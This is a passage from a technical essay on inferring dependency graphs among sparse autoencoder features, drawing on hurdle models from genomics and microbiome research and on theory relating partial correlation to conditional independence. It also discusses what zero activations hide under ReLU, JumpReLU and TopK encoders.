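"Centred" means they subtracted each gene's average positive value from its positive values and left the zeros alone. This step changed almost the whole linear network. Without it, linear regression gave a network much like the logistic one, because the positive values lay far from zero and varied little.

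In a larger sample of such cells, the non-zero values had a mean of 18.5 and a standard deviation of 1.9, so about 99% of a typical gene's variance came from switching on and off. For a rare SAE feature whose magnitudes had a standard deviation equal to their mean, switching on and off would account for about half the variance. A linear graph over raw activations therefore mixes firing and magnitude in proportions that differ from feature to feature.

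The second dataset had 4,431 genes but only 65 mouse dendritic cells, sampled two hours after exposure to a bacterial toxin. Each network had 700 edges. The linear network was star-shaped, with half its edges coming from 2.5% of the connected genes, while the hurdle network was more chain-like, with half coming from 7%. McDavid and colleagues then looked for pairs of functional gene categories joined by unusually many edges. The linear network had more than 100 such pairs, but only six linked a category to itself. The hurdle network had 57, of which 13 linked a category to itself, and the logistic network had no significant pairs.

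One would hope for direct edges to link members of the same functional category, so this mildly supports the hurdle model. The support can only be mild because there were just 65 cells and the correct network is unknown. An information criterion selected about 12,000 edges for the hurdle model and over 25,000 for each of the other two, but for three of the methods tested, the criterion had no minimum within the range of penalties tried.

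### Counts and proportions

Microbiome data are counts of DNA sequences. The total count per sample depends on the sequencing, so only the proportions are meaningful, and if one species grows, the proportions of all the others fall. The usual remedy is the centred log-ratio, which takes the logarithm of each count and subtracts the average logarithm for that sample. Zero has no logarithm, and the methods differ in how they handle zero counts.

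| Method | What it assumes about zeros |
|---|---|
| SPIEC-EASI | A zero can stand for a small positive count. |
| COZINE | A zero means absence and has its own probability. |
| Zero-inflated negative binomial | Some zeros mean absence, and others are low counts that came out as zero by chance. |
| Poisson log-normal | Every zero is a chance result of a low expected count. |

*Sparse and Compositionally Robust Inference of Microbial Ecological Networks* introduced SPIEC-EASI and found that its networks for the American Gut data were sparser and more reproducible than those of two correlation methods. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional zero-inflated network estimation for microbiome data*, object that the choice of the small count added to remove zeros can affect the result, and that the former zeros still form a spike that a Gaussian distribution would not have.

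COZINE, the method of Ha and colleagues, takes log-ratios of the non-zero values only, leaves the zeros in place and fits the hurdle model. It uses the plain group penalty, which they acknowledge can miss edges when the four numbers differ greatly in size. In simulations from the hurdle model with 60 taxa and 200 samples, COZINE ranked edges best in every setting but one, a chain-like network with links only through $G$, where the Ising model did better. On mouth samples from 86 leukaemia patients, COZINE found 59 edges among 63 genera and the Ising model found 117.

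The negative binomial and Poisson models describe the counts directly. A zero-inflated model has two sources of zeros, whereas a hurdle model has one, and Beveridge and colleagues found that using one in place of the other can badly worsen the fit when outside variables strongly affect the data. Network methods must also model the dependence between species. HARMONIES fits a zero-inflated negative binomial first and then estimates a graph. Poisson log-normal networks place a Gaussian graph over the hidden logarithms of the expected counts, so they are related to the latent graph. Prost, Gazut and Brüls (2021), in *A zero inflated log-normal model for inference of sparse microbial association networks*, use a continuous distribution instead of a count distribution, arguing that Gaussian graphs work poorly on such sparse data.

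Few of these methods suit SAE activations. The encoder computes activations exactly as real numbers, so they have no counting noise to model. They also have no fixed total. Taking log-ratios would subtract the average log activation of a token's active features from each active feature's log activation, which would create dependence where there may have been none. The hurdle model does suit SAE activations, because it was designed for continuous values with exact zeros.

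### One table, many networks

These methods can infer almost entirely different edges from the same data. Kishore, Birzu and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring microbial co-occurrence networks from amplicon data*, ran COZINE, HARMONIES, SPRING, SPIEC-EASI and several others on one table of gut bacteria. The networks had 33 of 68 nodes in common but only 8 of 202 edges. Some of this difference is expected because the comparison included correlation methods, which detect a different kind of edge and generally find more of them.

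Tuning explains some of the remaining differences between methods. *OneNet* (Champion, Momal and colleagues, 2024) compared methods on simulated data and found that they differed in precision at the same level of stability under resampling, but had similar precision and recall when each contributed the same number of edges. A comparison of linear, firing and hurdle graphs over the same features should therefore probably use the same number of edges in each graph.

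Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. The newest benchmark, *From 16S rDNA-seq count data to microbial interactions* (Mariotto, Baldan and colleagues, 2026), tested 18 methods on data from simulated communities whose species compete for resources and feed on each other's by-products. With default settings, the methods found only 17% of the true edges on average, though about 80% of the edges they reported were typically correct. With 50 species and more than 500 samples, plain partial correlation was the most accurate method in the paper's representative setting, ahead of both COZINE and HARMONIES.

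That result supports the linear graph more than one might expect from the SPRING simulations, where regression on raw counts did badly. Mariotto and colleagues computed the partial correlations after a log-ratio transformation that left the zeros in place, much as COZINE does. The hurdle likelihood apparently added nothing in that setting. However, their simulated data contained fewer very sparse species than real data do, so the benchmark provides little evidence about variables that are zero 99.9% of the time.

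### Directions from zeros

*Directed Graphical Models and Causal Discovery for Zero-Inflated Data* (Yu, Drton and Shojaie, 2020) proves that we can often tell $a \to b$ from $b \to a$ with zero-inflated data, which we can't do with Gaussian data. In the paper's model, each variable follows a hurdle distribution given its parents (the variables with arrows into it). The variable's log odds of being non-zero and its mean when non-zero are polynomials in the parents' values and on/off indicators.

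Two variables show how this works. Suppose the true direction is $a \to b$, and $b$ is more likely to fire when $a$ is strong. Among the tokens where $b$ is silent, strong values of $a$ are then under-represented. The non-zero values of $a$ on those tokens follow a bell curve multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{c_0+c_1y_a}},$$

which is no longer a bell curve. If the direction were $b \to a$, the model would require an exact bell curve there. Only one direction fits.

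The theorem requires every parent's magnitude to affect the log odds that its child is non-zero. If $a$ affects $b$ only by being on or off, and their magnitudes are otherwise unrelated, both directions of the edge fit equally well. This would apply to rare features linked mainly by firing together.

In simulations with five or nine variables, an exhaustive search using the correct form of the model almost always found the true graph when the sample was large. Exhaustive search is feasible up to about 15 variables. For larger graphs, Yu and colleagues use a greedy search that changes one arrow at a time. For 1,951 T helper cells and 61 genes, they first estimated an undirected hurdle graph, then split it into connected components and directed the edges within each. The same approach would work for the small components of the LessWrong graph, but not for its 98-feature component.

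It is less clear whether the arrows would mean anything. The encoder computes all the features in a layer at once from the same activation vector, so none of them causes another. The proof also depends on the magnitudes following the exact shape of the bell curve. If they don't, a search could choose an arrow's direction merely because it better compensates for the mismatch.

### What it would take for SAE features

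All of this evidence for hurdle graphs comes from biology. One obstacle to using them on SAE features is the number of parameters. For a dictionary of 131,000 features, the hurdle model has about 34 billion pairwise coefficients, four times as many as the Ising model. COZINE took three hours on 2,029 taxa with 95% zeros. If its running time grows with the square of the number of variables, 131,000 features would take well over a year on the same hardware, even with only 86 observations. Screening and parallel computing would shorten the running time.

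Rare firing is a harder problem. Information about a pair's four coefficients comes mainly from the tokens on which both features fire. A pair with ten joint firings has only ten such tokens for estimating all four, and in practice the estimate will depend mostly on the count of joint firings, as it does in the Ising model. Modelling magnitude as well as firing is therefore worthwhile only for features that often fire together.

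The Gaussian shape is the assumption most likely to fail. Yu and colleagues could ignore that gene measurements are never negative, because the smallest non-zero value in their data was 7.89, far from zero. They leave a version restricted to non-negative values for future work, since its normalising constant has no closed form. An SAE feature has no such gap between zero and its smallest activations if those activations are the upper tail of a bell-shaped pre-activation distribution. For a feature that fires on 0.1% of tokens, non-zero values would then be most common at the threshold, and their frequency would fall almost exponentially above it. A feature whose concept is clearly either present or absent might have activations distributed more like gene measurements.

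A partial remedy is to apply a strictly increasing transformation to each feature's non-zero activations before fitting, chosen to make them roughly bell-shaped. Such a transformation leaves the activation graph unchanged. It corrects each feature's own distribution but not the assumed form of the links between features. If the log odds of one feature firing, or its mean magnitude when it fires, depends non-linearly on another's magnitude, the hurdle regression can still give a non-zero coefficient to a third feature that has no direct link to the first, just as linear regression can.

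## When a zero partial correlation still means conditional independence

A linear graph over SAE features can have the right zeros even when the data are not Gaussian. The legal-text features are far from normal, but the partial correlation of the two narrow ones was exactly zero, as it should have been. Baba, Shibata and Sibuya (2004), in *Partial correlation and conditional correlation as measures of conditional independence*, conclude that conditional independence has "no close ties" with zero partial correlation unless the data are normal. A little algebra shows which non-Gaussian data are exceptions.

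### Where a false edge comes from

Let $A$ and $B$ be two features and $Z$ all the others. *The Locally Gaussian Partial Correlation* (2019) distinguishes two ways of holding $Z$ fixed. Conditional correlation compares $A$ and $B$ only among tokens with the same values of $Z$. Partial correlation subtracts from $A$ and $B$ only their best linear predictions based on $Z$. The two agree for Gaussian data. In *Equivalence of Partial and Conditional Correlation Coefficients*, Baba and Sibuya (2005) found a few other families of distributions where they agree, including one whose components have a fixed sum.

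In general they differ, and the difference has a simple form. Write $n_A(Z)$ for the gap between A's true average at a given $Z$ and the best linear prediction of A from $Z$. Then

$$\text{partial covariance of A and B} = E[\mathrm{Cov}(A,B\mid Z)] + \mathrm{Cov}\big(n_A(Z),\, n_B(Z)\big).$$

The first term is the conditional covariance averaged over tokens, which is zero when A and B are conditionally independent. The second term produces false edges. If a straight line underestimates both A and B in the same contexts, their errors are positively correlated, and the linear graph joins A to B.

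The second term vanishes if the conditional mean of either feature given $Z$ is linear in $Z$. In *A cautionary note on robust covariance plug-in methods*, Nordhausen and Tyler (2014) credit Baba and colleagues with the usual version of this rule, which is that conditional independence implies zero partial correlation when the regression on the other variables is linear. They suspect few people know that this implication can fail when the regression is not linear. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) includes an exercise on finding a counterexample.

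Justus and Vieira (2026), in *Covariate-adjusted statistical dependence representation through partial copulas*, give an extreme example of conditionally independent variables with a large partial correlation. Let $Z$ be a standard normal variable, and let A and B each equal $Z^2$ plus separate noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Given $Z$, only the noise is left, so A and B are independent. But $Z^2$ is uncorrelated with $Z$, so linear adjustment removes nothing, and the partial correlation is $2/(2+\sigma^2)$, or 0.95 when $\sigma^2 = 0.1$.

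### A theorem for on/off variables

Prediction from a single on/off variable is always linear, because a straight line passes through any two points. In *Structure estimation for discrete graphical models*, Loh and Wainwright (2013) worked out when this makes a zero in the precision matrix imply conditional independence.

When four variables in an Ising model form a chain, with every field set to 0.1 and every coupling to 2, the precision matrix has zeros exactly where the chain has no edges. When they form a ring with the same fields and couplings, the precision matrix has no zeros, although each variable is still independent of the one opposite given the other two.

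The ring's false entries are very small, however. Summing over its 16 patterns gives a partial correlation of 0.003 for opposite variables, compared with 0.105 for neighbours. With the usual standard error of $1/\sqrt{n}$, it would take nearly 400,000 observations for the false link to reach two standard errors. Each variable in this model is on 98% of the time, but swapping on and off gives variables that fire 2% of the time and leaves the partial correlations unchanged, so the example is closer to sparse features than it looks.

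Loh and Wainwright's general result covers any graph over discrete variables, provided every pattern of values has positive probability. It uses a triangulated version of the graph, with edges added until every loop of four or more variables has a shortcut across it. The triangulated graph consists of fully connected groups, and neighbouring groups share a few variables, called a separator. If the dataset also includes the products of the on/off variables within each separator, its inverse covariance matrix has a zero entry for any two variables with no edge between them in the triangulated graph.

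In a tree (a graph without loops), every separator is a single variable, so the ordinary precision matrix has the correct zeros without any added products. The same holds for triangles that touch only at their corners. Even in a graph with larger loops elsewhere, a pair of variables has a correct zero if a single on/off variable separates them.

Products become necessary when a separator has two variables, because a function of two on/off variables has the form

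$$a + b\,C_1 + c\,C_2 + d\,C_1C_2,$$

and an ordinary linear regression leaves out the last term. In the ring, adding the product of variables 1 and 3 gives a zero for the pair 2 and 4. The entry for 1 and 3 stays non-zero, because the triangulation joined them. Loh and Wainwright acknowledge the practical difficulty, which is that choosing the right products requires knowing the graph already.

If a variable has more than two values, each value except zero needs its own indicator. An edge then corresponds to a block of entries in the inverse covariance matrix, and if the graph is a tree, a missing edge corresponds to a block of zeros.

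These results are about exact covariances, but Loh and Wainwright also prove that standard estimators can use them with finite samples. For an Ising model whose separators are all single variables, the graphical lasso followed by a threshold recovers every sufficiently strong edge once the sample size is of order $d^2\log p$, where $d$ is the largest number of neighbours. The proof assumes an incoherence condition like the one for Gaussian data. In simulations on chains, grids and random graphs, nodewise linear regression needed about as many samples as logistic regression, although on the graphs with loops its predictors included products of variables.

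### One broad feature and its narrow ones

As in the legal-text example, let C fire on 1% of tokens, and let A and B be on/off features that never fire without C and are independent given C. This breaks the theorem's condition that every pattern be possible, but the straight-line argument doesn't need that condition. A and B are interchangeable here, so the three-variable formula that Waldorp and Marsman give reduces to

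$$\rho_{AB\mid C} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)-K}{\mathrm{Var}(A)-K}, \qquad K = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,C)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(C)}.$$

$K$ is the part of A's variance, and of the covariance between A and B, that linear prediction from C explains.

**C is on/off.** A and B each fire on half of C's tokens. They fire together on 0.25% of all tokens, so $\mathrm{Cov}(A,B) = 0.0025 - 0.005^2 = 0.002475$. A's variance is $0.005 \times 0.995 = 0.004975$. The other two quantities are $\mathrm{Cov}(A,C) = 0.005 - 0.005\times 0.01 = 0.00495$ and $\mathrm{Var}(C) = 0.0099$, which make $K = 0.002475$. The partial correlation is

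$$\frac{0.002475-0.002475}{0.004975-0.002475} = 0.$$

**C has magnitudes.** Suppose that C's activation, when it fires, has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and that A and B still fire on half of C's tokens whatever its magnitude. None of the covariances changes, but C's variance rises to $0.01\times 2 - 0.01^2 = 0.0199$, which cuts $K$ to 0.001231. Now

$$\rho_{AB\mid C} = \frac{0.002475-0.001231}{0.004975-0.001231} = \frac{0.001244}{0.003744} \approx 0.33.$$

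A's probability of firing is zero when C is off and one half when C is on, whatever its strength. A linear regression on C's magnitude can't fit this step. When C fires at its average strength, the best line predicts a probability of about 0.25. It underestimates A and B by the same amount there, which creates the false edge. Recording C as on/off restores the first case, where the partial correlation is zero. A hurdle regression handles both cases because its predictors include C's on/off indicator and its magnitude.

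The size of the error depends on how much C's magnitude varies. If $c$ is the standard deviation of that magnitude divided by its mean, the false partial correlation for a rare C is about $c^2/(1+2c^2)$. This is 0.01 when the standard deviation is a tenth of the mean, as in the single-cell gene data, and 0.17 when it is half the mean.

A threshold may still fail to separate the false edges from the true ones. When C was on/off and had twenty narrow features, the linear graph kept the 20 true edges to C and dropped all 190 edges among the narrow features. The next table repeats that calculation with magnitudes instead of on/off values.

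| Standard deviation of C's magnitude, relative to its mean | Partial correlation of each narrow feature with C (20 true edges) | Partial correlation between narrow features (190 false edges) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The false edges are as strong as the true ones when the standard deviation equals the mean, and stronger when it exceeds the mean. One broad feature could therefore cause all the edges within a cluster of narrow features in a linear graph, even though the broad feature is in the dictionary and included in the regression.

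**A and B respond to C's strength.** Recording C as on/off is no cure when the narrow features depend on how strongly it fires. Suppose that A and B each fire with probability 0.9 when C's magnitude is above its median, and with probability 0.1 when C fires below it. They still fire on half of C's tokens overall, so with C as on/off $K$ is 0.002475 again. But they now fire together on $\tfrac12(0.9^2+0.1^2) = 41\%$ of C's tokens instead of 25%. That makes $\mathrm{Cov}(A,B) = 0.0041-0.000025 = 0.004075$ and

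$$\rho_{AB\mid C} = \frac{0.004075-0.002475}{0.004975-0.002475} = \frac{0.0016}{0.0025} = 0.64.$$

Keeping the magnitudes helps only a little. If they follow an exponential distribution, the partial correlation is about 0.55.

A and B are independent given C's magnitude, so they have no edge in the activation graph, but they do have one in the firing graph. An Ising model would correctly give the pair a coupling of about 3, the logarithm of $(0.41/0.09)^2$. It would be a mistake to read that edge as a link between activations.

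Loh and Wainwright's treatment of variables with several values fits this case. It represents C with two indicators, one for weak firing and one for strong firing. A's chance of firing is then 0.1 times the first indicator plus 0.9 times the second, which is linear, so the partial correlation returns to zero. The result is exact only because A's chance of firing is constant within each level of C. If that chance rose smoothly with C's magnitude, some dependence would remain within each level, though finer levels would reduce it.

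### A feature that needs two others

Some narrow features probably depend on a combination of conditions, such as a date in a legal document. Let $C_1$ and $C_2$ be on/off features that fire independently, each on 10% of tokens. When both fire, A and B each fire with probability 0.8, independently of each other. Otherwise, neither A nor B fires. A and B are conditionally independent given $C_1$ and $C_2$.

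A fires on 0.8% of tokens, which gives it a variance of $0.008 - 0.008^2 = 0.007936$. A and B fire together on 0.64%, which gives a covariance of $0.0064-0.008^2 = 0.006336$. A's covariance with each parent is $0.008 - 0.008\times 0.1 = 0.0072$, and each parent's variance is 0.09. Since the parents are independent, their contributions add:

$$K = 2\times\frac{0.0072^2}{0.09} = 0.001152, \qquad \rho_{AB\mid C_1,C_2} = \frac{0.006336-0.001152}{0.007936-0.001152} = \frac{0.005184}{0.006784} \approx 0.76.$$

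The best linear prediction of A is −0.008 when neither parent fires, 0.072 when one does and 0.152 when both do, while the true probabilities are 0, 0 and 0.8. The regression badly underestimates both A and B on the tokens where they fire. The data are already on/off, so removing magnitudes can't help. Adding the product $C_1C_2$ to the regression fixes the problem, because A's probability of firing is exactly 0.8 times that product. Loh and Wainwright's theorem also uses this product, since $C_1$ and $C_2$ together separate A from B.

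A logistic regression does not need the product. If each parent has coefficient $J$ and the intercept is $1.39 - 2J$, the log odds are 1.39 when both parents fire (a probability of 0.8), $1.39 - J$ when one fires, and $1.39 - 2J$ when neither does. As $J$ grows, the probabilities in the last two cases go to zero, so the model fits perfectly in the limit and gives B a coefficient of zero.

A lasso penalty stops the coefficients from growing that far. The model then underestimates the probability that A fires when both parents fire, and B, which fires only on those tokens, makes up part of the difference. With exact probabilities and a penalty of $\lambda = 0.001$, each parent gets a coefficient of about 4.1 and B gets about 1.3. This penalty is smaller than the theoretical scale $\sqrt{\log p/n}$, which is about 0.003 for 32,768 features and a million tokens. B's coefficient shrinks to zero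 only as the penalty does, so at realistic sample sizes the firing graph can contain this false edge too.

Additive logistic regression cannot represent some combinations of the parents. For example, if A and B each fired when exactly one of the two parents did, no coefficients would fit, with or without a penalty, so B would help to predict A.

### Which links are close to linear

Linear graphs are safe where a feature's expected activation is a weighted sum of the other features' activations. Near-duplicates should come close to this, since their activations are roughly proportional, and so should a feature whose activation scales in proportion to a broader one's. The false edge between two features disappears if either feature behaves this way. For example, a narrow feature that matches C's activation would have no false edge to a sibling, even if the sibling's activation were a step function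 of C's.

Thresholds, conjunctions and variable magnitudes all break the rule, and all three seem likely in a dictionary of rare features. SAE encoders apply a threshold by design, and even a chain of Gaussian variables acquires an indirect edge when its lower values are cut off. The published feature graphs don't show how often the resulting curves are steep enough to matter. A simple check of a reported edge would be to find the strongest neighbour that its two features share and plot each feature's average activation against the neighbour's activation. If both plots showed a flat step, the edge would be suspect.

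Using robust statistics to handle variable magnitudes can make matters worse. Nordhausen and Tyler consider estimators that replace the covariance matrix with one less sensitive to extreme values. Most of these can give nonzero values for independent variables, whereas the ordinary covariance matrix gives zero. In one of their examples, two independent variables take the values 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.48, 0.45 and 0.07, and a well-known robust estimator gives them a correlation of −0.5. Skewed data cause this problem, and feature activations are extremely skewed. Computing the estimator on differences between pairs of observations fixes the problem when all the variables are independent. But for a rare feature, an estimator that concentrates on the most typical half of the data would be using almost nothing but zeros.

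Justus and Vieira propose a more thorough fix. They replace each variable with its rank among the values it could have taken given $Z$, and study the joint distribution of these ranks, called the partial copula. If A and B are conditionally independent, the ranks are independent even when the relationships are curved. But the method assumes continuous variables and requires estimating the whole distribution of each feature given all the others, which is far harder than estimating a linear prediction.

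### Real links that leave no edge

The linear graph can also miss a real dependence, because the first term of the decomposition is an average. Suppose A, B and C each fire on 1% of tokens, and A and B fire at that rate whether or not C does. Suppose also that A and B fire only together where C fires, and never together where C is silent. They then fire together on 0.01% of all tokens, as often as independent features would. All three pairwise correlations are zero, and so is the partial correlation of A and B given C, although A and B determine each other wherever C fires. An Ising model would miss this three-way interaction too. Justus and Vieira construct a continuous version, in which the correlation of two variables rises from −1/3 to 1/3 as the third increases and averages to zero. Their partial copula misses the dependence for the same reason.

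A false link can also cancel a real one. Suppose, as before, that C's magnitudes have a standard deviation equal to their mean, but that A and B fire together on an eighth of C's tokens instead of a quarter. Their covariance falls to 0.001225, almost exactly $K$, and the partial correlation is −0.002. It would be −0.5 if C were recorded as on/off. A linear graph over raw activations would have no edge between A and B, even though they strongly exclude each other.

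Exact cancellation happens only by coincidence. Loh and Wainwright prove that, for almost every choice of the model's parameters, a true edge has non-zero entries in the matrix containing all the products their theorem requires. But a lasso also removes small coefficients, so a near-cancellation is enough to lose an edge.

Nordhausen and Tyler point out that variables with a joint elliptical distribution are never conditionally independent unless they are Gaussian. For example, a sample from the multivariate *t*-distribution, a common model for data with extreme values, is a Gaussian vector multiplied by a single random scale, so an extreme value of one variable makes extreme values of the others more likely. The precision matrix of this distribution can still contain zeros, and a graph that leaves out an edge wherever there is a zero will miss a real dependence each time.

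### Is Gaussian selection on SAE codes inconsistent?

A wrong likelihood is not enough to make Gaussian graph selection inconsistent, though Bhalla and colleagues give that as the reason it is inconsistent on SAE activations. The graphical lasso has the wrong likelihood for an Ising model, yet it converges to the right graph when every separator is a single variable. Loh and Wainwright still call the graphical lasso "inconsistent in general", because most graphs with loops lack that property.

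The conclusion is probably still right for the activations as recorded. One broad feature of variable strength and two narrow ones are enough to produce a false edge that never goes away, even though their graph is a tree. Loh and Wainwright's guarantee for trees doesn't apply, because it requires an indicator for each value of a variable and the linear graph uses a single number per variable.

For activations reduced to on/off, the case against Gaussian tools is weaker. The false edges then come from separators of two or more variables and from magnitudes that the indicators discard. Real feature graphs are unlikely to be trees, because dictionaries seem to contain features with several parents; Shen and colleagues needed multi-parent relations to describe theirs. But the resulting errors range from 0.003 in the ring to 0.76 in the conjunction. Both count as inconsistent, yet a linear graph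 with errors as small as the ring's would still be usable.

Loh and Wainwright also offer a linear method that is consistent for any discrete graph with few neighbours per variable. It regresses each variable on the other variables and on products of up to $d$ of them. With 131,000 features there are about 8.6 billion pairwise products, so the method first needs a screen to narrow the candidate neighbours. In their simulations, they kept the $2.5d$ candidates most correlated with each variable, which gives ten candidates and 375 products for $d = 4$. Such a screen would be risky for SAE features. In the conjunction example, A has a correlation of 0.80 with B but only 0.27 with each parent. If ten other features fired under the same conditions as B, the screen would exclude both parents.

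The Ising model that Bhalla and colleagues prefer avoids the conjunction's false edge only when the penalty is negligible, and it also discards magnitudes. Running nodewise linear regression on the same on/off data would show how much the choice of likelihood matters. If it produced nearly the same edges as logistic regression, curvature would be a minor concern for that dictionary. If the two graphs differed, the pairs with an edge only in the linear graph would be the natural ones to check for conjunctions.

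## What a zero activation is, and what the autoencoder's design imposes

The hidden-Gaussian approach treats a zero as a value below a cut-off, and the hurdle approach treats it as an absence. Biologists have to infer which is right, but SAE researchers can look at the pre-activations of the inactive features.

### What each activation function hides

| Activation function | A feature is silent when | What its zero can hide |
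|---|---|---|
| ReLU | its pre-activation is zero or below | zero or a negative number |
| JumpReLU | its pre-activation is not above its own threshold | a negative number or a small positive one |
| TopK | $k$ other features have larger pre-activations, or its own is not positive | anything up to the smallest value that made the top $k$ |

Mechanically, every zero is a pre-activation that fell below a cut-off and was set to zero. For ReLU and JumpReLU the cut-off is fixed, as the truncated copula model requires. For TopK it changes from token to token depending on the other features' pre-activations, so the copula model doesn't have even the right form.

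The hidden number need not measure a faint amount of the feature's concept, however. Let $w_a$ be feature $a$'s row of the encoder, $d_b$ the dictionary direction of feature $b$, and $e$ the part of the activation vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Substituting the reconstruction into the encoder gives feature $a$'s pre-activation as

$$z_a = \text{constant} + \sum_b f_b\,(w_a\cdot d_b) + w_a\cdot e.$$

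When $a$ is silent, $f_a = 0$, and the sum contains only the other features that are firing, each weighted by how much its direction overlaps with $w_a$. Such overlaps are unavoidable with 131,000 directions in a few thousand dimensions. A faint trace of $a$'s own concept could appear only in the last term. Training also does little to make the total meaningful, because the reconstruction is the same whether the total is just below the feature's cut-off or far below it.

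Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) provide the best recent evidence on these hidden values in *Beyond a Bag of Features*. They put a noun into a short fixed sentence, added up to five adjectives one at a time (such as "yellow" before "shovel"), and recorded which features fired on the noun. Typically, 20% to 60% of the noun's features stopped firing, even though the noun still named the same kind of object.

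They then examined the pre-activations of the lost features, focusing on those the same SAE had also detected in earlier layers. For JumpReLU SAEs, they called a pre-activation near zero if its absolute value was within the feature's threshold, and negative if it was below that range. In Gemma 3 270M, about 80% of these features were near zero on the noun and few were negative. The results for larger Gemma models and Llama 3.1 8B were broadly similar. In Mistral-7B, whose SAEs use a ReLU, almost all were negative.

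Part of that contrast may come from how it was measured. A ReLU has no learned threshold, so Bolik and colleagues used a fixed cut-off of 0.1, which they derived from an argument about angles and call pragmatic. Pre-activations also grow with the length of the activation vector, so a band set by this cut-off can be much wider relative to typical pre-activations in one model than in another. An inactive ReLU feature has a pre-activation of zero or below, so it can fall only in the lower half of the band.

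In GPT-2 small with TopK SAEs, most of the lost features were neither consistently near zero nor consistently negative. The most likely explanation is that many still had clearly positive pre-activations but fell outside the top $k$. A zero produced this way does not mean that the feature was absent or that its value was low.

All of these features had just dropped to zero after a small change to the sentence. A typical zero is, for example, that of a legal-language feature on a token in a cake recipe, and there is no reason to expect the same pattern there. A histogram of one feature's pre-activations over random tokens would be more informative. A single smooth hump running through the threshold would favour the cut-off reading, and a separate cluster above the threshold would favour the absence reading.

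A dictionary entry's activation can be zero because a feature pointing in the opposite direction is present. In the toy models of *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), two known features can point in opposite directions along one axis, and the SAE learns a single dictionary entry for both. One such entry matched a feature's axis almost perfectly (absolute cosine similarity of 0.9997) but with the sign reversed, and it never fired for that feature. Its zeros included strongly negative pre-activations that occurred when that feature was present.

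An SAE can also use two entries for such an axis. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "pressure too high" and "pressure too low". If the two encoder directions are exact opposites and neither bias is positive, the two features can never fire together, and a graph will show a negative link that the non-negativity rule created. This may not often matter for interpretation. When Wieciech and colleagues trained SAEs whose features could take either sign, a blinded audit seldom found a nameable opposition between a feature's positive and negative sides.

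### A full dictionary has no precision matrix

Suppose the cut-off reading is right anyway and the latent graph is the goal. Since the pre-activations are available, nobody needs to estimate their correlations from ranks full of ties. Their covariance matrix follows from the encoder weights and the covariance $\Sigma_x$ of the activation vector:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(z) = W_{enc}\,\Sigma_x\,W_{enc}^\top .$$

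The activation vector of Gemma 2 27B has 4,608 entries, according to *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026), so $\Sigma_x$ is a 4,608 × 4,608 matrix. A product of matrices can't have a higher rank than any of its factors, so the covariance matrix of the 131,072 pre-activations has rank at most 4,608. This means that at least 126,464 independent combinations of pre-activations never vary, and the covariance matrix has no inverse, however many tokens are sampled.

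A graph defined directly by conditional independence is no better. For any two features, the other 131,070 pre-activations almost certainly determine the activation vector in every direction that affects the encoder's output, so they also fix the pre-activations of those two features. A fixed quantity is independent of everything, so no pair has an edge, and the literal latent graph of the full dictionary is empty.

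The copula's increasing transformations don't help. If the other pre-activations determine $z_a$, they also determine any increasing function of it, whereas in a Gaussian vector with an invertible covariance matrix no variable is determined by the rest. Software would still return a graph, because the copula method repairs its correlation matrix and the graphical lasso's penalty keeps the problem solvable. But the estimate would depend on the penalty to supply information missing from the data. Even when the graphical lasso is given the true covariance matrix, its estimate grows without limit as the penalty shrinks.

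The copula model requires the features of a trained SAE to be jointly Gaussian across tokens, after transformation. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a related result that does not support this assumption. It splits each pre-activation into a fixed shift, which comes from the average activation vector, and a signal that varies by token. It shows that the shifts are approximately Gaussian across features in a newly initialised SAE, but each feature's shift is the same for every token.

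Choosing a subset of features makes the covariance matrix invertible, provided the subset has at most 4,608 members, their encoder directions are linearly independent and the activation vector varies in every direction. The graph then depends on which features are chosen. Suppose an activation vector has two independent entries of equal variance, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and three features have pre-activations $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1+x_2$. The first two features have no edge between them when considered alone. Pairing either one with the third gives an edge, with a correlation of 0.71, while all three together have no precision matrix.

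Larger subsets also leave less of each pre-activation's variance unexplained by the other members. If the encoder directions were random and the entries of the activation vector were uncorrelated with equal variance, the unexplained share in a subset of $m$ features would be about $1-(m-1)/4608$, or 98% for 100 features, 78% for 1,000 and 13% for 4,000. Real activation vectors vary much more in some directions than in others, so the share would probably fall faster. A latent graph over a few dozen related features is reasonable, but its edges are conditional only on those features.

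The linear graph is still possible, because applying $\sigma$ breaks the exact linear relations. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ have an invertible covariance matrix.

### Exactly k features

TopK causes a different problem for the firing graph. If exactly $k$ features fire on every token, most on/off patterns are impossible. With 512 features and $k=16$, about $10^{30}$ of the $10^{154}$ patterns remain. This violates the positivity condition in the theorem that Bhalla and colleagues cite for the Ising model. They object to Gaussian methods because the number of active features is fixed, but that objection also applies to the Ising model.

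Whether feature $i$ fires now follows from which other features fire. If $k-1$ others fire, it must fire, and if $k$ do, it can't. For any pair, when $k-1$ of the remaining features fire, exactly one of the two does. If either could be the one that fires, the two are dependent given the rest, whatever they represent, and the true firing graph has an edge between them.

The couplings also lose their zero point. Add a constant $c$ to every one of them. Each allowed pattern has exactly $k(k-1)/2$ pairs of firing features, so

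$$\sum_{i<j}(J_{ij}+c)\,s_is_j=\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}\,s_is_j+c\,\frac{k(k-1)}{2}.$$

Every pattern's weight grows by the same factor, and so does $Z$, so the probabilities don't change. The same cancellation happens with on/off coded as ±1. Adding a separate $a_i+a_j$ to each coupling also leaves the probabilities unchanged if each field $h_i$ drops by $(k-1)a_i$.

The data therefore can't determine whether a coupling is positive or negative, so its sign depends on the penalty. Among equivalent sets of couplings, a lasso penalty selects the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which puts each feature's median coupling at zero. A positive coupling then means only that two features go together more than is typical for either of them.

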